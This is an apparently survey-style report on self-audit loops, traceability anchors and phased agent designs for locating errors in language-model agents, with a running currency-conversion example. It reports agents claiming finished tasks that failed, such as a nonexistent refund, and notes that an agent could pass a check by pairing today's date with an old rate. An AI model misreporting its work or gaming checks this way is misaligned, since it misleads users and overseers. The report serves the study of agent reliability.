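# Self-audit loops and traceability anchors for finding and fixing errors in language-model agents

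## What are self-audit loops and traceability anchors?

Self-audit loops and traceability anchors are two techniques for finding and fixing errors in language-model agents. These agents are systems in which a model such as GPT or Claude works through a task over many steps and takes actions. In a self-audit loop, the agent checks its draft or planned action against stated criteria, revises it and checks again before releasing or carrying it out. A traceability anchor is an identifier in the log that links a claim, an action or a file to the step and evidence that produced it. Both are used with a third technique, which divides the work into named phases, such as retrieval, planning and action, each with a fixed purpose and output format. The three techniques are meant for agents that fail without an error message, produce a result that looks sound and leave a long log in which nobody can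 identify the step that went wrong.

### Agents, steps and traces

On its own, a language model turns text into more text. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies planning, memory and tool use as the capabilities that turn a model into an agent. OpenClaw, the open-source assistant the paper examines, can send messages, browse the web and work with files.

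The model runs in a loop. It reads the task and what has happened so far, writes some reasoning, and requests a tool call, such as a database query. An ordinary program called the harness runs the tool and returns the result to the model, and the loop repeats. The harness also determines what text the model receives and can write a log without the model's help, which is important for tracing errors.

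A step is one model output or one tool call, together with the input it received. The trace is the stored record of all the steps in one run; many papers call it a "trajectory". Step counts are not always comparable across studies. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counts the model's thought, its action and the environment's response as a single step, so the same run has fewer steps by that count.

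Suppose a bookkeeping agent has to enter a supplier's invoice for 1,240 euros in a ledger kept in dollars. It reads the invoice (step 1), looks up the exchange rate (step 2), multiplies (step 3), makes the ledger entry (step 4) and writes a closing report (step 5). At step 2 it picks up an outdated rate of 1.05 dollars to the euro instead of the correct 1.10, so it enters 1,302 dollars instead of 1,364, an error of 62 dollars. The agent makes no new mistakes after step 2. Its multiplication is correct, the ledger accepts the number and the closing report looks normal.

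### Why the errors are hard to diagnose

When ordinary software breaks, it usually stops and prints an error, but agents often carry on. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) uses the term "false success" for runs in which the agent reports a finished task but the system's own data show otherwise. For example, an airline agent might tell a customer that a refund has gone to their card when no refund exists. In simulated airline and retail service, between 45% and 48% of failures were false successes. The share was 3% in a telecom setting where the simulated customer could check the result independently, though Advani cautions that one such setting is not enough to establish the cause of the difference. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in everyday apps, the share was 75.8%, but that figure covers older models such as GPT-4o and only failed runs in which the agent had explicitly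 declared success or failure.

Rahman and colleagues use a looser measure that doesn't require a false claim. Human annotators marked the first mistake in 2,518 runs across software engineering, computer use and science. In 84.1% of the failed runs in software engineering and computer use, the last step looked correct by itself.

Conventional monitoring can miss an agent's errors. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, followed one personal-assistant agent in continuous use, guarded by 4,286 unit tests and 827 governance checks. People looking at the output caught roughly 70% of its silent failures, while the tests and health checks kept passing during most of the failures. The 70% comes from a single system and may not hold for others. Wu considers the most dangerous failures to be those in which the model turns an error into fluent, plausible text for the user. *When Tools Fail,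 Agents Fabricate* (2026) traces fabricated answers to the moment an agent first receives faulty data and accepts it, before any retry or loss of direction. The invoice agent makes much the same mistake when it accepts an outdated rate.

Mistakes also tend to start early in a run and cause a visible failure much later. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) recount the run of an agent in a simulated software company. It had to get the location of a code repository from a colleague, Alex Turner, and then start a server. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited for a reply for the remaining 81 turns. In the 95 failed runs they analysed, the fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through, and the median distance from the fault to the visible failure was 67% of the run. A language model annotated the runs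 under a protocol that marks the earliest deviation leading to the failure, which pulls the estimate towards the start. Still, the general pattern fits the human labels of Rahman and colleagues.

Longer runs are more likely to contain a mistake, even when each step is reliable. If every step has the same small chance *e* of going wrong, independently of the others, a run of *n* steps contains no mistakes with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. At an error rate of 1%, that probability is about 61% for 50 steps and 13% for 200 steps, the length of the longest runs in Rahman and colleagues' collection.

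Real errors, however, are not independent. In software engineering, Rahman and colleagues found that the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Suppose, as a simplification, that the chance of an error depends only on whether the previous step was wrong. The software figures then imply that about 4.8% of all steps are wrong in the long run, since 0.030 / (0.030 + 0.596) = 0.048. If errors were independent at that rate, about 25% of 28-step runs (the average length on the software tasks) would have no errors. Because errors cluster, about 43% have none. For a given overall error rate, the simple formula therefore overestimates how many runs contain errors and underestimates how many errors each of those runs contains.

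A mistake doesn't necessarily make the task fail, since 30.5% of the runs that contained one still succeeded. But clustering makes the failed runs harder to diagnose, because most of the visible errors result from earlier ones. New mistakes made up 58% of the mistakes in the first third of a run and only 39% in the last third, so a reader who works back from the end of the trace will mostly find the effects of earlier mistakes.

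### Three mechanisms, four claims

Some evidence suggests that checking could help. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A self-audit loop is meant to make the agent use such evidence in time. In the invoice case, the criterion "the rate carries today's date" would stop the entry. A criterion that only repeats the multiplication would let it through, because 1,240 times 1.05 is 1,302. Phases would separate the lookup from the entry, giving the check a definite place in the run. An anchor would link the ledger entry to step 2 and to the rate stored there.

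Self-audit loops and traceability anchors can be said to work in four senses. Detection means establishing that something is wrong. Location means identifying the step at which it went wrong. Repair means correcting the output and whatever followed from it. Reliability means that the agent gets more of its tasks right across repeated runs. Jin and colleagues make a similar distinction between reliability and traceability. They define reliability as consistent and safe performance across repeated runs and changing conditions, and traceability as the possibility of reconstructing afterwards how an action came about. A complete trace can show how an agent produced an entry even when the entry is wrong.

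Detecting an error does not always show where it occurred. A reviewer who knows that the correct figure is 1,364 dollars can see that the entry is 62 dollars short, but cannot tell from the output alone which step went wrong. An agent that had misread the invoice as 1,183.64 euros and converted it at the right rate would have produced the same 1,302 dollars.

Knowing which step went wrong doesn't guarantee a repair either. If the outdated rate is in a file, an agent that retries step 2 will fetch 1.05 again, and if the report has already gone to a tax adviser, correcting the ledger won't recall it. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to the point just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of their 95 runs. In 31% of the runs, something flagged a deviation but no response removed it. This last result carries less weight because the sample contains only failed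 runs, which excludes any run that a successful response rescued.

Correcting an entry does not make the agent more reliable. If the accountant changes 1,302 to 1,364 by hand, the agent will still make the same mistake on tomorrow's euro invoice. Adding a new check might even cause errors in entries that the agent previously got right.

The four do not strictly build on one another, because an agent can get good results without ever acknowledging a mistake in its text. In software engineering, Rahman and colleagues found that the agents' reasoning did not acknowledge the error in 76% of cases, yet the agents solved the task 72% of the time because failing tests and error messages led them to correct it. Agents operating a computer usually acknowledged the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback that each environment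 supplies. The tasks also differed, so the comparison cannot isolate feedback as the cause, but it shows that a high rate of noticing errors is a poor indicator of success.

### Origins in auditing and software engineering

The rule of checking a claim before accepting it comes from financial auditing. An accountant applied it to agents in a LessWrong forum post, *I applied Audit standards to LLM agents. It reliably exposes hidden assumptions*. His agent had built him a bookkeeping site that logged him out at random, and he had spent a day watching the agent try and fail to find the fault.

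His method is called Recursive Execution Decomposition, or RED, a name that a model came up with. The model splits a planned or finished task into its component actions, and keeps splitting those until going further makes no sense. It matches each of these atomic actions to the resources and knowledge it needs, then has to state whether anyone can verify the match and how to repeat the verification. Anything that fails this test counts as missing, however plausible it sounds. The accountant had the model go five levels deep and got more than 120 atomic actions, about 70% of them unverified. Many of the gaps were duplicates. The underlying problems were missing dependencies, unsettled assumptions and unspecified function parameters, even for something as basic as writing a file.

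This is one case with no controlled comparison. The model both wrote the list and marked each item with a tick or cross, so the 70% is its own count. The accountant does not report how many of the gaps were real, or whether closing them stopped the logouts. He concedes that the splitting will miss things but argues that a partial list still makes the rest easier to find. That is reasonable but untested. In the invoice example, RED would stop the agent at the exchange rate only if the splitting made the rate's date a separate item. If the list just said "look up the rate", the agent would tick that item and continue.

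Anchors come from a different source, requirements traceability, which software engineers use to follow each requirement forwards to the design, code and tests that implement it, and backwards to its origin. A bookkeeper can likewise trace the 1,302 dollars back to the rate of 1.05, then trace that rate forwards to every other invoice the agent converted with it. Correcting only the one entry would leave those invoices uncorrected.

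"Traceability anchor" is not an established technical term, and papers use similar terms in different ways. In *ReqToCode* (2026), an "anchor point" is a generated piece of code that represents one requirement, so that a broken link stops the program from building. *Anchor Architecture* (Tsai, 2026) comes closest to the term as used here. It defines an anchor as an identifier bound to a location and a time, and argues that this binding must happen when the artifact is created because any later reconstruction is guesswork. It also attributes traceability failures to missing anchors rather than opaque reasoning, but supports this claim only with definitions and a worked example, not measurements. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses "anchoring" to mean committing an agent's log to a public blockchain, which lets outsiders verify that nobody has altered the log but does not show whether the recorded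 steps were good.

This report uses "traceability anchor" only to mean a logged identifier that ties a claim, an action or a file to the step and evidence behind it. If the ledger contains one, anyone who doubts the 1,302 dollars can go directly to step 2. To find the error, though, someone still has to doubt the figure and know that 1.05 was out of date.

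## How does dividing work into phases help locate an error?

When each phase of an agent's work has one job and a prescribed form of output, a program can check what each phase passes to the next and catch some faults there as violations of that form. In the invoice example, the retrieval phase might have to deliver the currency pair, the rate, the rate's date and its source. A program compares the date with today's before the agent multiplies anything. The outdated rate of 1.05 fails that check, so an investigator only has to read the retrieval steps.

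Without phases, the same agent might write in a single message that the rate is 1.05, so the invoice comes to $1,302. A person can follow that sentence, but a program has no date field to compare and no set step at which to compare it. The accountant's RED method also splits up a task, but it relies on the model to check off the items.

A failed check points to the right phase only if the earlier checks would have caught an earlier fault. Suppose a run has 28 steps in four phases of seven. With perfect checks, the first failure narrows the search from 28 steps to seven. Now suppose each check misses one in five of the faults in its phase, and the next check catches four in five of those. Of every 100 faults, the check on the phase where the fault occurred catches 80 and the next one catches 16, so about one alarm in six points to the wrong phase.

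*A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning* (Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson, 2026) describes a seven-phase question-answering agent. Its harness ignores a step's own report that it has finished and instead checks the step's postcondition, a statement that must be true once the step is done. About 90% of postconditions state that a value exists under an agreed name, which a program can confirm by matching text. The rest go to a logic solver or, failing that, to a language model. When a check fails, the harness logs the type of failure, such as bad retrieval or incorrect computation, and the agent makes a new plan.

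One of their test questions asked how many thousand hours the runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to reach the Moon at his marathon pace. In one run the agent looked up the speed of light instead and answered 0.0003561723 hours, when the expected answer was 17. A check that tests only whether a number is stored under the name "denominator" will accept the speed of light. The agreed names also caused failures, because a step sometimes stored its value under an unexpected name. Then either the check rejected that step or the steps that needed the value never started.

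The agent got only 9.4% of 53 questions right in a single pass. Lawton and colleagues attribute this mainly to unreliable web search and poor use of tools, and the model was small. They did not run the same agent without the checks, so the experiment illustrates the mechanism but does not measure its benefit.

### ReAct and the Structured Cognitive Loop

ReAct, an agent design that Yao and colleagues published in 2022, has no such boundaries. It runs the usual loop of reasoning and tool calls in a single growing prompt. That prompt is its only memory and also contains its decisions about what to do next and when to stop.

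*Structured Cognitive Loop for Behavioral Intelligence in Large Language Model Agents* (Kim, 2025) shows the difficulty with a small weather task. The agent must pick San Francisco if it is above 77°F there, otherwise Miami if it is above 82°F there, and otherwise New York. The weather tool returns 74°F for San Francisco and 84°F for Miami, so the correct choice is Miami. A sound run queries each city once and ends with a fluent message. A fragile run also ends with a fluent message, but it queries Miami twice, loses track of the 84°F reading and picks New York.

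Kim acknowledges that ReAct's visible reasoning makes this kind of mistake easier to diagnose, since a reader can spot the repeated query. But ReAct doesn't require the model to state which readings its decision is based on, so a program cannot detect that one is missing. Lawton and colleagues similarly note that ReAct traces are meant for human readers and that no program parses or verifies them.

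Kim's alternative, the Structured Cognitive Loop, takes memory and control out of the prompt. Each cycle has five phases:

1. Retrieval reads the current state of the task from an external memory.
2. In the cognition phase, the model proposes an action and cites the memory entries that justify it.
3. In the control phase, a lightweight program checks the proposal's preconditions and rejects repeated calls.
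4. The action phase carries out whatever control has approved.
5. The last phase writes the result back to memory.

In Kim's worked example, the agent checks San Francisco and Miami and counts anything above 77°F as hot. If both cities are hot, it books a flight to Miami. If only one is hot, it goes there, and if neither is, it sends an email saying the user is staying home. "Otherwise" it draws the weather for the warmer city.

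In the first cycle, the memory contains no temperatures, so the model proposes two weather queries. Control confirms that neither has run yet. The tool returns 68°F and 82°F, and the memory stores both with their time, source and unit. In the second cycle, the model identifies only Miami as hot and proposes a booking and an optional drawing. Control approves the booking and holds back the drawing until the confirmation code arrives. In the third cycle, control compares the outcome with the instruction and ends the run.

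If the agent had flown to the wrong city, this memory would help narrow down the cause. A wrong temperature would point to the weather tool, and a correct temperature with a wrong conclusion would point to the model. A booking made before both readings had arrived would point to control.

The example also contains two errors that the checks missed. The memory entry for "Only Miami is hot" cites Miami's 82°F as evidence but not San Francisco's 68°F, although "only" depends on both. The instruction never calls for a drawing, because its first three conditions cover every possible case, but Control approved one and did not catch the error in its final comparison with the instruction. A reader can find both errors by comparing the log's content with the task, but a check of the entries' form alone would miss them because the form was correct.

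Kim compared the Structured Cognitive Loop with four prompt-based agents, including ReAct, using the same model and tools. In three simple scenarios, the agent had to choose a city by temperature, send an email only if the recipient was in a contact list, or generate an image only if a condition held. Each agent ran 120 episodes per scenario, or 360 in all. The loop succeeded in 86.3% of its episodes, compared with 70.5% to 76.8% for the other agents. It also made fewer redundant tool calls, with 0.47 per episode compared with 0.89 to 1.12 for the others.

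The 9.5-point gap to the best of the other agents would have a margin of error of roughly 6 points if the episodes were independent. The episodes came from only 36 templates, so the real margin is probably wider.

Kim then removed components, in the travel scenario only. Without the external memory, success was 80.1% and redundant calls rose to 0.89 per episode. Without control, success was 78.6% and the agent sometimes acted too early. With both removed, the agent performed about as well as the prompt-based agents. Memory and control both seem to contribute, but the 86.3% is an average over all three scenarios, so comparing against it gives only a rough idea of how much each removal lowered success. The loop's instructions also require the model to back every proposal with evidence, and Kim attributes part of the drop in unsupported statements to them. No ablation separates the effect of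 those instructions from that of the phases.

Kim predicted that the traces would make errors easier to locate and concludes that the log shows where an episode went wrong, but none of the reported figures measures how easy it is to locate an error. They cover success, closeness to the instruction, redundant calls, reuse of earlier readings and unsupported statements. A direct test would give reviewers failed runs from both designs and count how often they identify the step that went wrong. The closest evidence is Kim's observation that the loop's remaining failures mostly came from poor proposals, such as an email draft that missed a formatting requirement, while the other agents failed in more varied ways.

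A follow-up paper, *Bridging Symbolic Control and Neural Reasoning in LLM Agents* (Kim, 2025), reports zero policy violations on similar tasks. The policies are rules such as "must cite evidence" and "avoid redundant calls". If control refuses every proposal that breaks a rule, zero violations is the expected result, and it is little evidence of whether the permitted actions were right.

### Reasoning that a program can query

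The Structured Cognitive Loop divides an agent's work between calls to the model, but the reasoning within a single call can be divided in a similar way. In *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning as a list of named steps, each with its inputs and outputs. The notation looks like Python but does not have to run. Each task has a small set of step names, so a program can load the steps into a table and query them.

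Leng and colleagues' main tasks are medical calculations from a patient's notes. In the Formulas task, the model fills in and solves a given formula. In the Rules task, it works through a list of rules and adds up what each contributes to a score. Suppose the model's first step lists five rules, but only four rule evaluations follow. A query that compares the two counts shows that the model skipped a rule, without requiring medical knowledge or the right answer. The researchers call such a query a structured audit and wrote theirs by hand.

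The format did not make the model less accurate overall. The structured version averaged 59.9% across ten benchmarks, and a version trained by the same procedure to reason in ordinary prose averaged 59.1%. The structured version did better on Formulas (83.6% against 75.9%) and Rules (43.2% against 38.4%), but worse on a set of graduate-level science questions (34.3% against 38.4%). Some of the medical gain may come from the source of the training examples rather than their format. Claude models wrote the structured examples, while many of the prose examples were worked solutions supplied with the datasets.

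The audits varied a great deal in how well they picked out wrong answers:

| Task and audit | Traces that failed the audit | Accuracy when it failed | Accuracy when it passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules: one evaluation step per rule | 14.0% | 21% | 47% |
| Rules: contributions summed correctly | 20.3% | 26% | 48% |
| Formulas: output well formatted | 22.0% | 77% | 86% |
| Formulas: arithmetic exactly right | 49.0% | 84% | 83% |

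The arithmetic audit was useless as a warning because it mostly flagged harmless rounding. It required exact equality, while the benchmark allows any answer within a tolerance.

The summing audit on Rules was much more informative, since 74% of the answers it flagged were wrong, although more than half of all answers on that task were wrong anyway. The published rates imply that the audit flagged only about 27% of the wrong answers. Each flag identifies a specific flaw in a specific part of the trace, which is what someone trying to locate an error needs. But that flaw may not be what made an answer wrong, since about a quarter of the flagged answers were right.

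Hand-written audits take work for every new task, so Leng and colleagues also tried "typicality audits", which use only the order of the step names. They fit a statistical model to these sequences, as one would model the order of words in a language, and rank the traces from least to most usual. This doesn't require knowing which answers are correct.

On Formulas, 97% of the most typical third of traces had correct answers, compared with 72% of the least typical third. On Rules, the figures were 57% and 32% with one of the simpler models. The method depends on the usual way of working being a good one. When Leng and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 3.5 do the Rules task in the same notation, its most typical traces were correct about 14 percentage points less often than its least typical ones, although the difference was not statistically significant. A low score also applies to the whole sequence,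 so a reviewer can use it to choose which trace to open but not to identify the wrong step.

### Typed claims and typed actions

A record can also label each claim with the kind of support it requires. Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, propose a record format that assigns a type to every claim before anyone tests it. Their example is a one-sentence argument that schools should pay for music teaching to improve results in mathematics, because pupils who have music lessons do better in that subject. It contains three claims:

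- Music students score higher. This is a statistical claim, and suitable data can settle it.
- Funding lessons would raise scores. This is a causal claim, and the statistics alone cannot support it, because family income might explain both the lessons and the scores.
- Schools should fund the lessons. This is a practical claim that also depends on the alternatives, the side effects and a judgement about what school money is for.

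The example record marks the statistical claim as provisionally accepted if the data support it. It marks the causal claim as deferred and lists the missing evidence, such as a trial that assigns lessons at random. It marks the practical claim as rejected in its current form, because that claim depends on a causal premise nobody has established. A reader can then see that the argument failed at the step from the statistical claim to the causal claim, which a single verdict on the whole sentence would not have shown.

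Part of this check is simple enough to automate. If the premise says that two things are correlated and the conclusion recommends an intervention, the wording alone is a warning sign. TRACE adds the rule that an agent may not make a lasting change, such as storing a memory or approving a plan, without a record that includes a verdict.

Chang and Chang present the format as a design and give no performance results. Its weakest point is assigning types to claims, which a language model will often do. They acknowledge that a claim with the wrong type makes every verdict that depends on it unreliable. They propose measuring how accurate the typing is and, when the stakes are high and confidence in the type is low, deferring the claim or passing it to an outside judge.

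A coding agent's actions can have types too. The harness can block any command unless the agent declares its type and gives a reason. One such scheme has seven types: gathering information, making a permanent change, testing a hypothesis, verifying finished work, setting up, undoing an earlier change, and cleaning up. The same command may have a different type depending on why the agent runs it. For example, running a test suite counts as testing a hypothesis if the agent expects a particular failure, but as verifying if the agent wants to confirm finished work.

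The harness can compare each command with the agent's declaration. If the agent declares that it is only gathering information but the command deletes or writes to a file, the harness can block the command without understanding the task. A plain log of commands doesn't allow this check because it doesn't record what the agent claimed to be doing. The comparison is shallow, however. A program that looks for words such as "delete" will miss a script with a harmless name that overwrites a file.

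It would not stop the bookkeeping agent either, because fetching an outdated rate is still gathering information. The reason field might help more, because an agent testing a hypothesis has to state its belief and what would refute it. If the agent writes "I believe 1.05 is today's rate, and an older date on the file would show otherwise," a reviewer knows to check the file's date. However, the stated reason may not be what actually drove the action.

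### Does imposed structure cost accuracy?

The main objection to all of these schemes is that forcing a model into a format may make its work worse. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) cites 2024 experiments by Tam and colleagues in which strict formats reduced reasoning performance by 10% to 30%. One likely cause is that some formats put the answer before the reasoning, so the model commits to an answer too early. The paper attributes the trouble with its own phased prompt to the same mechanism. That prompt helped when used alone but did worse inside longer prompts that asked for the conclusion first.

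In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) compared ten models' accuracy in free text with their accuracy when they had to use one of four formats, including JSON, a notation programs commonly use to exchange data. All six models with openly available weights lost accuracy on average, and most of the loss came from the request for a format. The losses ranged from 0.9 to 6.6 points when the prompt only asked for the format, and from 2.3 to 8.7 points when software also blocked any output that didn't follow it.

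Three of the four commercial models gained one to three points on average when the format instruction appeared only in the prompt. The fourth, the older GPT-5 nano, lost 5.2. These results support the view of Lee and colleagues that structured output does not inherently lower scores. However, GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on mathematics when software forced its output into XML.

The way a harness obtains structured output can affect accuracy more than the format itself. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o-mini solved about 60% of a set of hard mathematics problems in free text and 51% when the only requirement was valid JSON, but this difference was not statistically significant. With detailed JSON instructions, it solved 34%. When the harness forced it to reply with a function call, the usual way of requesting a tool, it solved 10%, because it filled in the arguments without writing any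 reasoning first. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and the exact numbers won't carry over to current ones. But a phased agent runs the same risk if it only lets the model fill in a form at each phase boundary.

Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting the model reason freely first and then put the result into the required format. An agent can do the same by reasoning freely within a phase and filling in a fixed form at its end. However, the form may then differ from the reasoning it summarises, so an error in the reasoning may be missing from the record.

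A related objection is that better models make the structure unnecessary. *OpenAI's Model guidance* for GPT-5.5 advises developers to avoid step-by-step instructions "unless the exact path matters". According to the guide, older prompts often spelled out the process because earlier models needed help to stay on track, but with GPT-5.5 such instructions can add noise, narrow the model's search and make its answers mechanical. This is a vendor's advice about one model, and the guide gives no supporting measurements.

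The same OpenAI guide still tells developers to have software enforce the output format, give the model explicit success criteria and ask for implementation plans that show where each requirement is met. It advises them to prescribe what the model must deliver, but no longer how it gets there. Phases that exist only as instructions in a prompt conflict with this advice, but phases that the harness enforces at the boundaries mostly don't, because they leave the method open within each phase.

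Defenders of structure can also accept some loss of accuracy. Leng and colleagues state that their main aim was to make reasoning easier to analyse, with accuracy secondary. Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how many errors the audits catch. Suppose an agent working in free text gets 50 of 1,000 invoices wrong, all unflagged, and imposing structure raises that to 70 but allows an audit. For fewer errors to go unnoticed than with free text, the audit must catch more than 20 of the 70, or about 29%. The summing audit on the Rules task, at about 27%, would fall just short, though several audits together might catch enough.

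That calculation leaves out the time people save when they know where to look, which none of these studies measured. If an undiagnosed failure takes a day to sort out, as it did for the accountant with the faulty login, even a modest saving could justify a few extra errors. If most failed tasks are easy to rerun, it probably won't. A developer can also limit the extra errors by imposing structure only where a particular fault would otherwise go unnoticed. For example, the bookkeeping agent might get no instructions on how to find the exchange rate but have to fill in a field for its date.

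## How does a self-check before output work?

The date on an exchange rate prevents a bad ledger entry only if the agent or the harness reads it before the entry goes in. A self-audit loop places that reading between the draft and its release. The loop runs as follows:

1. The agent drafts its output or planned action and attaches to each claim the evidence behind it.
2. The agent or the harness tests the draft against a written list of criteria.
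3. For every failed criterion, it records which claim failed and which step the claim came from.
4. The agent revises the parts of the draft that the record names.
5. The agent or the harness tests the whole draft again, including the parts that passed before, because a revision can damage them.
6. If everything passes, the agent releases the draft. If something still fails, it revises again until it reaches a limit on rounds, then stops and hands the case to a person.

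In the invoice example, the draft fails the criterion about the rate's date and the record points to step 2, so the agent looks the rate up again and corrects the entry. If the rate comes from a file that nobody has updated, every retry will fail the same way, so the agent should escalate after the second failure. If it had to keep revising until it passed, it might write today's date next to the old rate, which would satisfy the criterion but leave the entry wrong.

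### Criteria that a draft can fail

A draft can clearly pass or fail a rule such as "Every finding cites a file and line." A program can look for the file name and line number, open the file and confirm that the line exists, and two people who apply the rule to the same draft will nearly always agree. The instruction "Check your work" doesn't specify what to look at or what counts as a failure, so a model can satisfy it by replying "I checked and found no problems" whatever the draft contains. The model may also have no more information than it had when it wrote the draft, and it is doubtful how well it can find its own mistakes in that case.

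*Self-Critique Loop* is a published checklist for coding agents that look for security flaws and quality problems in software. It belongs to GitHub's *Audit Integrity Skill*, a set of instructions in the public awesome-copilot repository. Before delivering a report, the agent must make a second pass with three checks:

- Every finding must cite something concrete, such as a file and line, and the agent removes any finding that has no supporting evidence.
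- The agent must have evaluated every category that its method calls for, and it writes "None detected" for a clean category instead of leaving it out.
- Every finding rated critical or high must come with a specific fix that someone could implement.

Some agents also run checks specific to their job. For example, agents that use STRIDE, a scheme that sorts threats to a system into six categories, must confirm that they considered all six for every data flow and every trust boundary. A trust boundary is a point where data passes between parts of a system with different levels of trust. A report on a system with four boundaries and six flows should therefore contain 60 verdicts, which a program can count.

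Such checks test less than they appear to. Suppose the agent reports that line 88 of a login file puts a user's text straight into a database query. A program can confirm that the line exists and that any quoted code matches it, but it cannot easily confirm that the line is dangerous, because earlier code may have cleaned the text. The agent can also write "None detected" without having looked. Even so, a false "None detected" gives a reviewer a definite statement to refute, while a missing category is easier to overlook.

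The rule about removing findings can also make the second pass delete a correct finding, if the agent noticed a real flaw but didn't record where it is. It would be safer for the agent to look for the line first, and pass the finding to a person if the search fails.

The same GitHub skill includes a quality gate that requires the agent to score its own report at least 8 out of 10, on a scale that starts at 1. Unless each score is defined, nobody can show that a report deserved a 7, so the gate is much closer to "check your work" than to the file-and-line rule. The checklist includes no measurements of how much the second pass improves a report.

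### When does one revision help?

Even a well-designed check is followed by a revision, and a revision can make a right answer wrong. Let *a* be the share of drafts that are right to begin with. The fix rate *r* is the share of wrong drafts that the revision makes right, and the break rate *h* is the share of right drafts that it makes wrong. Afterwards, the right drafts are those that were right and stayed right, *a*(1 − *h*), plus those that were wrong and got fixed, (1 − *a*)*r*:

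new accuracy = *a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

Subtracting *a* gives a change of (1 − *a*)*r* − *ah*, so revision helps only if (1 − *a*)*r* is greater than *ah*. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that this formula is an accounting identity, which holds exactly for any set of tasks scored by the same rule before and after revision. It may not accurately predict the change on new tasks, because the rates depend on the tasks, the instruction and the information the model receives.

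Suppose an agent gets 800 of 1,000 invoices right before it revises its answers, with a break rate of 5% and a fix rate of 15%. The revision makes 40 of the 800 correct answers wrong and corrects 30 of the 200 wrong ones, so accuracy falls from 80% to 79%. With a fix rate of 25%, it corrects 50 and accuracy rises to 81%. Accuracy stays at 80% if the fix rate is 20%.

When an agent is more accurate, revision must fix a much larger share of its errors to be useful. Suppose 95% of its entries are correct and revision breaks 2% of those. Out of 1,000 entries, revision then breaks 19 of the 950 correct ones. Only 50 entries were wrong to begin with, so it must fix more than 38% of them to improve accuracy.

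| Initial accuracy | Fix rate needed if 2% of right drafts break | Fix rate needed if 5% break |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 6% | 15% |
| 80% | 8% | 20% |
| 90% | 18% | 45% |
| 95% | 38% | 95% |
| 99% | impossible | impossible |

The needed fix rate is the break rate multiplied by *a*/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the agent's accuracy before the check. The multiplier rises with accuracy because a more accurate agent has more right answers to break and fewer wrong ones to fix. As Reitich notes, it is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%, so at 95% no fix rate can make up for a break rate above about 5.3%. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) makes the same point about reasoning models that already answer most questions correctly.

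The fix rate may fall as well, since the mistakes that a better agent still makes are probably harder to fix. Better agents might also break fewer right answers, but the break rate would have to fall a lot. With a fix rate of 25%, a self-check lowers the accuracy of an agent that is right 80% of the time if the break rate is above 6.25%. For an agent that is right 95% of the time, the limit is 1.3%.

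Accuracy alone does not show how often a revision fixes wrong entries or how often it breaks correct ones. A drop from 800 to 790 correct entries could mean that the revision fixed 30 and broke 40, or fixed none and broke 10. To tell these apart, a developer has to store and score every draft both before and after revision. Even then, formatting can distort the result, as *The Calibration Floor* (2026) shows. If the scoring program cannot read the answer in the first draft, it marks that answer wrong, and a revision that only restates the same answer legibly counts as a fix. In the paper's experiments, formatting accounted for almost all of the difference between an apparent gain from self-correction and an apparent loss.

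A self-audit loop revises only the drafts that fail a check, so the fix rate becomes the share of wrong drafts that the check flags, multiplied by the share of those flagged drafts that the revision corrects. The break rate becomes the share of right drafts that the check flags, multiplied by the share of those flagged drafts that the revision makes wrong.

Suppose the check flags 60% of wrong drafts and 10% of right ones, and the revision then fixes half of the flagged wrong drafts and ruins 30% of the flagged right ones. Overall, 30% of wrong drafts get fixed and 3% of right ones get ruined. An agent at 80% accuracy rises to 83.6%, but an agent at 95% falls to 93.7%. If the check flagged every wrong draft, the second agent would still fall to 94.7%. Reducing false alarms from 10% to 2% would instead raise it to 95.9%, even if the check still missed 40% of wrong drafts. An accurate agent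 therefore needs criteria that correct work almost never fails. A rule about the date on a rate can meet that standard more easily than a model's general impression that something looks off.

A check can also trigger too few revisions. Zhang trained programs to decide, from the first answer alone, whether a model should revise it. On a causal-reasoning benchmark, one coding model's score rose from 56% to 84% when it revised every answer, but stayed at 56% when one of these programs decided which answers to revise. A developer who compares the check only with no revision will miss such losses.

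### Repeating the loop and knowing when to stop

If one revision helps, a second might help more. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to repeated rounds, assuming the fix rate *r* and break rate *h* stay constant. Accuracy then settles at *r*/(*r* + *h*), where fixes and breaks cancel out. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to that level by 1 − *r* − *h*.

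With a fix rate of 25% and a break rate of 5%, accuracy settles at 83.3%. An agent that starts at 80% rises to 81.0%, 81.7% and 82.2% in the first three rounds. With a fix rate of 15% and the same break rate, accuracy settles at 75%, so the same agent falls to 79.0%, 78.2% and 77.6%, while an agent that starts at 60% would rise towards 75%. The final level doesn't depend on the starting accuracy, so a loop that helps a weak agent can hurt a strong one.

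Yang and colleagues tested the formula on eight models and eight benchmarks by asking each model the question again for five rounds. Rates measured in a single round closely predicted accuracy in later rounds. The models were from the GPT-4 Turbo generation, and the experiments covered only revision without outside feedback.

Constant rates are a strong assumption for a working agent, because its task, feedback and prompt text all change. In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of changing conditions. A small model's success rate on school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 87% in two rounds of repair. From the third round, they gave the model a mismatched repair prompt, and by the sixth round its success rate had fallen to 12%. When the model made fresh attempts instead of rewriting the same one, its success rate never fell below 47%.

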